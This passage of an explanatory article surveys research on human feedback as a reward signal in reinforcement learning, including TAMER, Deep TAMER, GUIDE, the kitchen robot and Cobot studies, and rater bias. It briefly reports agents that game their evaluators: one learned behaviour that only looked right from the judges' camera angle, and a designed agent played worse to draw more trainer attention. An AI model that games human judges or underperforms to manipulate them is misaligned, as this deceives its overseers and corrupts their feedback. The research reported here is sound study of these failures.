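# Human Feedback as a Biased Teaching Signal in Reinforcement Learning

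## What is human reward, and how does it differ from environmental reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives rewards, which are numbers that score what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher ones. Usually a programmer writes the function that computes the rewards. Since at least 2001, researchers have also let people supply them. A person watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. People can convey a lot to an agent this way, often within minutes. But the rewards they give are biased in consistent ways, and an agent that maximises them like any other reward can settle on behaviour that nobody wanted.

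### States, actions and return

A robot is in a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a door beyond C. Its *state* is the cell it is in. In each state it has two *actions*, left and right, though going left from A only bumps it into the wall. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "always go right". After every action the robot receives a number, the *reward*. Suppose the programmer sets the reward at −1 for every move until the robot is through the door, so that a faster exit gives a higher total. This is *environmental reward*, which a programmed function computes from what happens in the task.

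An agent that looked only at its next reward would get nowhere here, since every move costs the same. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones weighted less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, a reward in the far future counts as much as the next one. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is called *myopic*. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the policy "always go right" and γ = 0.9, going right from A has the value −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. Bumping the wall first has the value −1 + 0.9 × (−2.71), or about −3.44. Going right is better because its value is higher, even though both actions earn the same immediate reward. At γ = 0, both values are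 −1.

### Poor but flawless, rich but flawed

*Human reward* consists of positive or negative numbers that a person gives an agent while watching it act. In the corridor, a trainer might press a key worth +1 when the robot goes right and one worth −1 when it goes left. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) described this signal and the programmed environmental reward as complementary. They called environmental reward "poor yet flawless" and human reward rich in information yet flawed.

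Their example of the poor signal is chess. A typical programmed reward gives +1 for a move that wins the game, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a stalemate and for every other move. Such a reward is *sparse*, because the agent receives a number that distinguishes good play from bad only once a game. It is also *delayed*. A blunder on move 12 earns 0, the same as the best move would, and the −1 may come thirty moves later, with nothing to show which move lost the game. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, count even a reward of −1 on every step as sparse, because a number that never varies does not distinguish one move from another. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became a standard hard case for the same reason. Its score changes so seldom that an agent has very little to learn from, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recent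 Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*.

A chess teacher who sees the blunder on move 12 can object at once. She has a model of where such moves lead, so when she says "bad" she is already judging the long-term consequences. The only delay is the time she needs to judge the move and press a key. She may comment rarely, but each comment separates play she approves of from play she doesn't. Likewise, the trainer's +1 for going right in the corridor behaves more like the action value Q than the reward r, because it includes a forecast of where the move leads. A myopic agent, which could learn nothing from −1 per step, can learn the corridor from the trainer's key presses. Knox and Stone's TAMER algorithm works on this principle.

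Researchers disagree about how literally to treat human feedback as a reward. Zhang and colleagues divide the algorithms into those that treat feedback as a reward, which rates only the current decision, and those that treat it as a value, which also takes into account what will follow. If each signal already includes future consequences, an algorithm that adds up a long series of signals counts the same consequences several times.

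Knox and Stone list mistakes, low standards and boredom as human flaws, and add that people have "many other imperfections". This loose list mixes errors that matter a great deal with errors that hardly matter.

Knox and Stone call environmental reward "flawless" as a matter of definition. The reward function and the rules by which actions change the state determine which policies are optimal, so the reward cannot be wrong about the optimum. But it is a flawless guide to what people want only where the program expresses what they want. This is true in chess, where the goal is to win and the rules define winning. Nobody knows how to fully specify success for a household robot or a car in city traffic, two examples from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), and an agent may earn a high programmed reward through a loophole.

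Outside such tasks, a disagreement between the two signals does not show which one is wrong. In the user study of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants often gave different ratings to recorded runs that had earned similar environmental returns. The paper interprets this as a sign that people have preferences the reward function leaves out. That may be right, but careless or biased ratings would produce the same pattern, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

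### Learning objective and task objective

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to come to her, so she rewards every action that fits this goal and withholds reward from the others. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, use this case to distinguish two meanings of "goal". The *task objective* is what the trainer wants done, here that the robot reach her. She ultimately judges the result by this objective, but the agent has no access to it. The *learning objective* is the quantity that the algorithm's designer chooses for the agent to maximise, such as the expected sum of future human reward.

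An agent can therefore maximise its learning objective and still do badly at the task, as happens in many cases in Knox and Stone's article. They call a policy "MDP optimal" if it maximises the return (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal description of a task in terms of states, actions and rewards) and "task optimal" if it best serves what the trainer wants. With human feedback, task optimality is what matters, so a policy is *suboptimal* if it falls short of the task objective, even when no other policy would earn more human reward.

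The distinction is easy to miss because trainers do not see the learning objective. Knox and Stone told their participants that pressing a key more often made the feedback stronger, but not what number each press stood for. Trainers also don't normally choose the discount factor γ, which belongs to the learning objective and means little without the length of a time step. Knox and Stone mention one project that used γ = 0.99 with time steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away had a weight of only about 0.134. In a grid world with steps of 800 milliseconds, the same γ gives that reward almost its full weight.

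Experiments need a way to score the task objective, so researchers tell the trainer what to teach, such as reaching a goal cell, and then count the steps the agent takes to get there. This is somewhat artificial, because a trainer teaching her own robot at home would have only her own judgement of how well it did.

### Bias and noise

Errors in human reward come in two sorts, and more feedback cures only one of them. Write the number that a trainer gives for action a in state s as

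h(s, a) = r(s, a) + b(s, a) + ε

where r is what an accurate judgement would have given, ε is an error that varies at random around zero, and b is an error that leans the same way each time. The random part is *noise* and the constant lean is *bias*. If the agent averages n independent signals for the same action, the variance of the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The bias stays exactly where it was.

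A trainer's feedback is noisy if, depending on her mood, she taps the approval key once, twice or not at all for the same good move. Over a hundred moves the taps average out to about one per move, so the noise only slows learning. Now suppose the trainer sits at an odd angle and mistakenly believes that the way out of cell B is to the left. She punishes the correct move on every visit, and the more feedback she gives, the more firmly the agent learns the wrong action. Something similar happened in an experiment that Kaufmann and colleagues recount, in which an agent learned behaviour that looked right only from the human judges' camera angle.

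*On Training in Imagination* (2026) formalizes this point for agents that improve by following an estimated gradient, the direction of change in the policy that would raise the return fastest. Averaging over more runs reduces the variance of the estimate, but a systematic bias in the reward remains if the total bias an agent collects depends on its policy. An error that added the same total to every policy would not change their ranking. For noise without bias, the paper concludes that if no amount of spending can reduce the noise below some floor, the best plan is to buy the cheapest annotations available and rely on their number. With biased annotators, that plan would produce a very precise estimate of the wrong gradient.

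Adding more raters helps only if their errors are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that neural networks often tolerate a lot of random label error with moderate loss of performance, but ordinary training does not remove errors that consistently lean in one direction. Raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, in which case a second rater largely repeats the first one's mistakes. Kaufmann and colleagues review several psychological biases that raters could share, including framing (the wording of a question shifts the answer), anchoring (earlier examples influence later judgements) and the undue weight people put on the beginning and end of what they watch.

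Much of the experimental literature simulates human feedback, so it tests how algorithms handle noise rather than bias. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, generates feedback from a known reward function, perturbs it at random, and leaves the biases of real people to future studies with human subjects. An algorithm that learns well from such feedback can handle random errors, but it has not been tested on bias, which is harder to handle.

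### Kinds of feedback

Human reward is one of several ways to teach an agent.

| Kind | What the person supplies | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Human reward | A positive or negative number while the agent acts | +1 as the robot goes right |
| Critique | A judgement that an action or answer was good or bad, sometimes with reasons | "Going left from B was wrong; the door is the other way" |
| Action advice | The action to take | "Go right" |
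| Demonstration | A performance of the task | The person steers the robot through the door |
| Comparison | A choice between two runs | "The three-move run is better than the five-move run" |

The boundaries between the categories in the table are not sharp. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, distinguish demonstration, which requires the teacher to carry out the task, from all other forms of teaching, which do not. They also distinguish guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones. Corrective feedback fits more than one category in the table because it comes after a wrong action but names the right one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds descriptive feedback, which is about a feature of the behaviour rather than a particular instance of it ("keep away from the left wall").

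Najar and Chetouani also use "critique" for any evaluative signal, including human reward. Kaufmann and colleagues rightly distinguish critique from human reward. A person can critique a recording long after the event, and the algorithm need not treat the critique as a number to be summed. A learning system can use the same thumbs-down as −1 in a sum or as evidence that a particular action was wrong, and these two uses can lead to different policies.

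Each kind of feedback requires a different skill. Zhang and colleagues observe that a sports coach often cannot match the athlete's performance but can still judge it. Similarly, people can evaluate a robot that has more joints than they do. Comparisons require even less skill, because the person does not need to keep a fixed scale in mind from one day to the next, but each answer provides little information.

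### The standard model of comparisons

To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to the reward behind them. Nearly all of this work uses the same one, under the name of the Bradley–Terry or Boltzmann model. If two runs A and B have total rewards r_A and r_B in the eyes of the person, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

One way to derive the formula is to assume that the person perceives each total with a random error, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks whichever total looks larger. The parameter β, the *rationality coefficient*, represents the precision of the person's choices. At β = 0 the person picks either run with equal probability, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better run approaches 1. In the corridor, without discounting, the three-move run totals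 −3 and a five-move run totals −5. The model predicts that a person prefers the shorter run 55 per cent of the time with β = 0.1, 88 per cent with β = 1, and more than 99.9 per cent with β = 5.

The formula uses only the difference r_A − r_B, so if a rater is equally generous to everything, the generosity cancels and does no harm. This is an advantage of comparisons over key presses.

The choices alone cannot determine β, since doubling β and halving all the rewards gives the same predictions. Many papers simply set it to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much this matters. They estimated β from a simulated person's feedback on four known reward functions, given five times each, and used the estimate to infer an unknown reward. When the person made many errors, the fitted β led to much better inferences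 than the default of 1. Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, because the probability that the model assigns to picking the worse of two options under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. A learner that assumes a very high β will therefore treat one mistake as strong evidence against the true reward.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that a fitted β improved inference when the person's errors were systematic. A low β helps by making the learner less sure of everything, but it cannot represent the direction of an error. Under the formula, people choose the better option more than half the time for any β above zero. Suppose that A is better but 70 per cent of raters choose B because of an attractive feature unrelated to the task. A *reward model*, a function fitted to human feedback to predict it, can match those choices only by scoring B higher. With β = 1, the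 fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of B, and a hundred times as many comparisons would only make that estimate more precise.

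## How well can an agent learn from human reward alone?

Human reward can teach an agent a usable policy within minutes, but in some tasks the agent then stops improving, and agents using environmental reward later pass it by a wide margin. Both findings come from work with TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a system introduced by Knox and Stone (2008). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER as "reward replacement" because the agent maximises predicted human reward instead of a task reward. The experimenters compute the environmental reward only to score the result, and the agent never uses it.

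### How TAMER works

The trainer of a TAMER agent watches it on a screen and can press a key for approval or disapproval at every time step. If she presses neither, the agent doesn't change what it has learned, since she may be looking away or may have finished training.

If she does press a key, the agent has to work out which action she meant. This is easy in Tetris, a game in which the player packs falling pieces into complete rows. The agent places less than one piece per second, so she can judge each placement before the next. In Mountain Car, a simulated car acts about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can react. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore divided the credit for each key press among several recent actions. They assumed a probability density f(x) for the trainer's delay x. An action that began tᵢ seconds before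 the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it receives the credit

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

which is the probability that she was reacting to that action. The credits add up to 1. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used a flat density between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, on the grounds that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds. Suppose the press comes exactly at the end of a time step. The latest action then gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, proposed a gamma distribution instead, which rises steeply and then tails off, because it resembles the reaction times that psychologists measure in visual search.

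The next step is regression. The agent keeps a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the reward the trainer would give for action a in state s. In the early versions this is a weighted sum of *features*, numbers that describe the state and the action. When a key press worth h arrives, the agent mixes the features of the recent actions in proportion to their credit, calls the result F, and adjusts the weights w:

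w ← w + α(h − w·F)F

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and α sets the size of the correction. With a single feature equal to 1, α = 0.5 and each press worth +1, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Recent presses count most, which suits a trainer whose standards rise as the agent improves.

The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted human reward, Ĥ(s, a). This in effect sets the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent relies on the trainer to consider long-term consequences. The model doesn't have to match her reward values, as long as it ranks the same action highest in each state. Knox and colleagues also tried a model that predicted reward from the state alone, and the agent did not learn appreciably. That model would have required the trainer to rank all the states against one another, whereas a model that uses both state and action only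 requires her to reward the best action in each state more than the alternatives.

The agent doesn't need random exploration if the trainer knows which actions are good. The trainer can punish an action until the agent predicts more reward from another one and tries that instead. If the trainer has never thought of the best action, the agent may never find it.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five were well versed in AI, and four had no background in computer science. The agents represented each placement by how it would change 22 features, including the ten column heights, the height differences between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes. Knox and Stone compared the results with published figures for agents that learned without a trainer.

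| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning (RRL-KBR) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method (CE+RL) | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER's early lead is large, but the table slightly overstates it. Knox and Stone write that policy iteration started from hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 lines a game, which is hard to reconcile with a score of zero at game 3. One version of the relational method also cleared about 42 lines by the third game, but its inventors rejected it because it had lost that skill by the fifth. At its peak, the best autonomous agent cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER.

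In Mountain Car, the car starts between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb out. Nineteen people trained three agents each for twenty episodes, and Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice. They compared the human-trained agents with Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns action values from the environmental reward, here −1 per time step. They gave Sarsa the same kind of linear model and tuned it twice, for the best total reward over 3 episodes and then over 20. Each tuning took fifty or more rounds of trial and error, which the comparison doesn't count, and this favours Sarsa.

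On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, after which the two did about equally well. Over the whole run, the TAMER agents needed fewer time steps than either version. These Mountain Car results are good evidence of fast learning but show little sign of a ceiling within twenty episodes. Knox and Stone wrote in 2010 that many autonomous agents overtake TAMER agents as the number of episodes grows. Tetris provides much stronger evidence of a low ceiling.

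### What causes the plateau?

Low standards, boredom, mistakes, a simple learner and short training could all have stopped the Tetris agents at 66 lines. The amount of feedback per game rose until the third game and then fell sharply, although the games lasted about as long as before. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. Knox and Stone say in one footnote that trainers usually stopped when the agent reached satisfactory performance, which suggests low standards. They say in the next that most trainers did not think they could train the agent to play any better, which suggests that the agent had stopped responding. Boredom would have produced the same drop in feedback, but the experiment did not measure it.

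There is good reason to suspect that the learning algorithm, rather than the human reward, limited TAMER's score. Knox and Stone's own Sarsa agent for Tetris also learned by small updates after each move, but from the "flawless" environmental reward. It did worse than TAMER, clearing only about 30 lines a game after hundreds of games. In their first paper, Knox and Stone thought the likely cause of TAMER's low peak was the combination of such updates with a constant step size. They also suspected the linear model. Some of the best Tetris programs used the same model, but they searched directly for weights that produced good play. TAMER needs weights that reproduce the numbers a person gives, and a weighted sum of 22 features may be too crude for that. The gap between 66 lines and 586,103 is therefore poor evidence about the quality of human reward.

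The sessions were short. Trainers without a computer science background could expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training, according to the instructions on the *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009). But most trainers chose to stop, so they were not held back by a lack of time. Much longer training would also have been impractical. A Tetris piece fills four cells and a row has ten, so a game of 586,103 lines takes about 1.5 million pieces. At one piece every two seconds, that game would last 34 days. No trainer could watch all of it to catch the rare mistakes that separate an excellent player from a very good one.

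Neither experiment counted the trainers' mistakes. In Mountain Car, though, results varied by trainer. Agents taught by the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while agents taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. All the trained agents used the same algorithm on the same task, so the difference must come from the trainers or from luck. Knox and Stone picked the two groups by their results, which guarantees some difference even if every trainer is equally good. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better, so technical knowledge did not set the best trainers apart.

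The Tetris and Mountain Car studies do not separate the effects of the feedback from those of the learner, because they neither tested one learner with both accurate and human feedback nor gave the same human feedback to different learners.

### Deep TAMER

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network and trained it on the Atari game Bowling, using the images on the screen. Each state consists of two successive images, or 51,200 numbers, far too many to learn about from a few minutes of key presses. The researchers therefore first trained part of the network to compress images from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct the images from them, which required no human feedback. They also stored every key press so the agent could learn from it repeatedly. Trainers pressed a key about once every 25 time steps, while the agent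 updated its model from the stored presses every 10.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes after a 10-minute practice session. After 7 minutes, the agents' average score passed the trainers' own average at the game. By the end, it had also passed a professional game tester's score, and six of the nine agents played better than their own trainers. A trainer can therefore teach an agent to play better than she does. Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images, and those agents failed to learn a useful policy.

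In Bowling, human reward also led to better long-run performance than the game's own score. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time scored between 35 and 70 points out of 270 even after days of training on the game's score, probably because that score is so sparse. How well an agent can eventually perform, and which signal leads to better final performance, depend on the task.

The comparison also shows that a learner can be too simple to use good feedback, but it does not explain why the linear model stalled in Tetris. There the model had well-chosen features and learned quickly at first, whereas it failed completely on raw images. Warnell and colleagues did not try Deep TAMER on Tetris.

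### Live ratings since 2024

Deep TAMER became a baseline for later systems. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) objected in *GUIDE* that most earlier studies had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers. They recruited 50 people with no prior knowledge of the tasks or algorithms. Each trainer moved a mouse pointer over a scale instead of pressing keys, so the agent received a continuous rating at every step. While the trainer gave feedback, a second network learned to imitate her, and it supplied ratings after she left. The tasks were Bowling, a search for treasure in a maze, and a game of hide-and-seek. With ten minutes of feedback, the success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than that of the same kind of agent without a trainer. But GUIDE adds the ratings to a sparse environmental reward, so this result does not show how well an agent can learn from human reward alone.

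In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used the recorded ratings to run one of the missing experiments, giving the same human feedback to different learners. They found that a trainer often rated nearly identical clips very differently at different times. They think trainers' standards shifted, so that trainers at first rewarded the agent for trying and later expected results. Lapses of attention would also make ratings inconsistent, and Ji and Chen's plots of clips and ratings don't distinguish the two explanations.

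To limit the effect of drift in a trainer's standard, Ji and Chen compare ratings only within windows of ten clips, or about five seconds, during which the standard should hardly move. Each window yields 45 pairs, and the clip with the higher rating counts as preferred unless the two ratings are almost equal. They then fit a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. For the 15 trainers with the highest scores on a set of cognitive tests, this method outperformed GUIDE's direct regression on the ratings in all three tasks. The ratings were the same, so the improvement came from how the learner interpreted them, which means that some of the apparent limits of human reward come from the algorithm.

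The trainers still mattered. With all 50 trainers included, the new method fell slightly below GUIDE in the treasure search. Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on each pair of clips, though voting would not remove a bias that all 50 shared. Agents trained on the votes did about equally well whether their own trainer was in the top 15 or not. In the maze and hide-and-seek tasks, they also outperformed agents trained on a detailed, expert-designed reward.

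Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, come close to running the other missing experiment, using accurate feedback from a simulated teacher. The teacher rated short stretches of behaviour by simulated robots according to the true reward function. The agent first learned to expect the minimum reward for 50,000 random movements, then fitted a reward model to the ratings and maximised the return. With as few as 60 ratings, it eventually performed about as well as an agent with direct access to the true reward. Learning from a small number of accurate ratings therefore need not limit an agent to poor performance.

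Deep TAMER did worse with the same teacher, but the test put it at a disadvantage. The teacher rated only what had happened in each stretch, and an agent with γ = 0 does not look ahead, so neither took future consequences into account. Muslimani and Taylor also ran a study with 16 people, who compared pairs of clips instead of rating single ones. Whether the agent would have done as well with real people's ratings remains untested.

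Researchers still use TAMER. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), for example, draws on it to study trainers' bias towards positive feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts it among the first methods that resemble modern preference training, because it also fits a model to human judgements and uses that model to choose actions. Newer systems still fit a reward model, but most no longer maximise only the next reward. The method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* asks people to rate recorded runs, for instance as bad, neutral or good, so reaction time no longer matters. It fits a reward model whose predicted returns put the runs in the same order as the ratings, and the agent then maximises the predicted return.

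## How do people reward a learning agent in practice?

A programmed reward function scores each action immediately and applies the same standard throughout training, and reinforcement learning algorithms rely on both properties. Experiments since 2000 have found that people don't score actions this way, but designers often leave the algorithm unchanged when a person takes over the scoring and assume that the person will behave like the function.

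### The kitchen study

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006). They built a video game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. The robot can turn left or right, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. To succeed, it must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The game has about 10,000 states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, earn a reward of −1 and send the robot back to the start.

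The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience. After each action it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Thomaz and colleagues set α to 0.3 and γ to 0.75, so a reward three steps away still had 42 per cent of its weight. Apart from the penalty for disasters, r came from the trainer, who could drag the mouse at any moment to send a number between −1 and 1. Trainers could also click on an object to show that the message was about that object. The algorithm ignored this, but the experimenters recorded it to find out what people meant.

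Eighteen people with widely varying experience of machine learning took part. They trained the robot for as long as they liked and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake it could then make by itself. All but one succeeded in this task despite the habits described below. A software error interrupted four sessions, and some analyses cover only the 13 people who finished the whole task.

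### Rewards for the next action

The instructions described the rewards as feedback and said that trainers could not tell the robot what to do, but many tried to anyway. For eight of the 18 trainers, fewer than half of their object rewards concerned the object that the robot had last used. The clearest sign was that 15 people rewarded the bowl or tray while it was still empty on the shelf and the robot was facing it. Since the robot had not yet achieved anything with the empty object, Thomaz and colleagues concluded that the trainers meant something like "use this next". In interviews, many participants confirmed that they had used object rewards this way, or had tried to.

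Q-learning applies a reward to the action the agent has just taken, and it cannot represent guidance about future actions. Suppose the robot has just put down the spoon by mistake and should pick up the bowl next. If the trainer sends +1 for the bowl to encourage this, and all the values are still zero, the update raises the value of putting down the spoon to 0.3.

The design of the game probably encouraged guidance. It invited people to click on objects and gave them no other way to point something out, so a trainer with two plain keys might give less guidance. But people also give this kind of feedback outside the game. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Breazeal and Stone (2012) point out that people react strongly when a child or a dog is about to do something harmful. They redesigned TAMER to accept feedback on intended as well as past actions, which lets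 a robot learn to avoid a catastrophe without first causing one. They used this version to teach a humanoid robot, Nexi, to navigate.

Thomaz and Breazeal later added a separate guidance signal to the kitchen game. In a summary of their 2008 journal article, MacQuarrie (2012) reports that people who had this signal taught the robot much more efficiently than people who could give only feedback. The information in the misdirected rewards was therefore useful once the algorithm could interpret it as guidance.

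### The lean towards approval

On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards in the kitchen study were positive. According to Knox and Stone, 16 of the 18 participants already gave mostly positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation that the robot earned more approval as it improved.

Knox and Stone then checked 46 trainers from their own earlier experiments, 27 in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car, adding up the values of the rewards instead of counting them. Forty-five trainers had given more positive reward than negative, and the other, in Mountain Car, had given equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game, and many of those agents averaged less than one line.

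Too much approval may be partly why those eight agents played so badly, so their trainers' totals mix cause and effect. Recordings avoid this problem because feedback can't change them. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, 14 people judged recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, half of which showed clear failures. The ratio of positive to negative feedback averaged 1.71 for the robot with a plain face and 2.65 for the robot with a cuter one. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061), but feedback leaned positive for both faces.

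A standard algorithm treats +1 and −1 as equal and opposite. A trainer who gives +1 for mediocre behaviour in effect shifts the zero point of the scale, so an agent that adds up its rewards may get more by going in circles than by finishing the task.

Thomaz and colleagues offered two explanations for why people reward the robot more than they punish it. People may treat the robot as a pupil that needs encouragement, and feel bad about punishing it. Several participants said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, people may give up on punishment because it seems to have no effect. A Q-learning agent immediately lowers its estimate of a punished action's value, but its behavior doesn't visibly change until it returns to the same state, so a trainer may well think the robot has ignored her.

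Follow-up experiments lend some support to both. According to MacQuarrie, positive and negative rewards evened out when people could reward the robot itself separately from giving feedback on the task, which is consistent with much of the approval having been encouragement. In another version, the robot responded to punishment by undoing its last action where possible. People felt less ignored, and the robot learned faster.

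But encouragement can't be the whole explanation. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues had 57 students give feedback to TAMER agents playing Tetris. They told 27 students that the agent was learning from their feedback and 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The second group had no reason to encourage the agent, yet positive reward outweighed negative in both groups. Guidance probably explains part of the positive bias in the kitchen task, since a trainer who wants the robot to use an empty bowl gives the bowl positive reward, whatever the robot has just done.

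Trainers' bias toward positive reward also depends on the agent. Knox and Stone recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to reach water in a 30-cell grid, and randomly assigned them to agents with different discount factors (γ). Of the 42 trainers in the final analysis, 28 gave more positive reward than negative, but the proportion varied greatly with γ.

| Discount factor γ | Trainers | Balance of reward |
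|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Positive for all |
| 0.7 | 8 | Positive for 5, negative for 2, even for 1 |
| 0.99 or 1 | 14 | Negative for most |

The remaining ten trainers had agents with γ = 0.9. One complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. The kitchen explanation also fits here, with reward and punishment swapped, since people seem to favour whichever key gets a response. A designer who measures the bias with one agent therefore can't assume that the same people would show it with another.

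### How much feedback people give

Unlike a programmed reward function, people may give less feedback when they get tired or think the agent no longer needs it. But Thomaz and colleagues found that the rate of feedback rose over the first three quarters of training, though they had expected it to fall as the novelty wore off. By the third quarter, many people were giving about one reward per action or more, compared with an average of 0.77 over the whole session.

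The interviews suggest why. Participants said they gave more rewards once they realised their feedback was helping. Many described the robot as learning in sudden leaps. Q-learning looks this way from outside because the results of earlier feedback often appear only after a restart. Participants also tried object rewards early on but dropped them when they saw no special effect, and the algorithm did in fact treat these rewards like any others. Trainers evidently work out a good deal about the algorithm, but too late for the most effective training, because Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

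Feedback can instead dwindle over months. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let members of LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, train a program that took part in their conversations. The training ran from May to October 2000. Cobot could, for example, raise a topic, introduce two people or start a "roll call", a word game in which others join in if they agree with a statement. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands, and Cobot also counted a hug or a spanking as a weaker signal. It took 63,123 actions on its own initiative. About one in twenty drew any feedback, and 254 users gave a total of 3,171 rewards and punishments.

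Isbell and colleagues found that Cobot had learned what its most active trainers wanted, even though its average reward fell over the five months, which researchers normally read as a sign that learning has failed. One of these trainers, User M, liked roll calls, and the policy that Cobot learned for this user chose them 99 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for random choice. User M still gave feedback less often as time went on. Isbell and colleagues think that satisfied users see no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour or to punish the occasional mistake. If so, an agent that treats silence as a lack of reward will undervalue the behaviour that satisfies its users.

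Isbell and colleagues' evidence for satisfaction comes from only two users, and they suggest boredom as a second cause of the lower reward. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so a routine that amused them in May could irritate them by October. The researchers had seen this often in the community but found it hard to measure. Satisfaction and boredom both lower the average reward, although a satisfied user wants Cobot to carry on and a bored one wants it to change.

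Users also gave very unequal amounts of feedback. User M supplied 594 of the 3,171 events, while 218 users supplied 20 or fewer each. If Cobot had learned one policy from the pooled feedback, a few users would have shaped its behaviour towards everybody. It therefore learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of the users present. For most users, it had too little feedback to find any clear preference.

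Knox and colleagues tested whether an agent could win back a trainer's attention by playing worse. They first found that students who believed they were critiquing a recording gave about as much feedback as those who knew they were teaching, and that the two groups' agents learned to play about equally well. For each measure, a Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by more than four to one.

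In the second experiment, with 79 trainers, one group trained an ordinary TAMER agent. Another trained an agent that tended to choose worse moves when recent feedback became less frequent. This agent reacted quickly because its measure of frequency gave most weight to the last few moves. If a trainer had long responded to every move, missing one lowered the measure from 1 to 0.2. A third group trained agents whose lapses depended on another trainer's feedback, to separate the effect of bad play in general from the effect of bad play in response to less frequent feedback.

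Across all trainers, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups, and the ordinary agents learned to play better. Knox and colleagues then excluded trainers whose agents never became competent, leaving 36. Among these, trainers gave the most feedback to the agents that reacted to neglect, though the difference from the ordinary agents was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Knox and colleagues regard this as the first demonstration that misbehaviour causes a teacher to pay more attention, but that claim is too strong for a marginal result in a group selected by its success.

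Even in this subset, more feedback did not produce better play. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on poor moves may teach an agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, whereas it needs to tell the best from the second best. Frustrated trainers may also have given less accurate feedback. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but either would make the number of key presses a poor measure of how much an agent can learn from the feedback.

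### Standards that move

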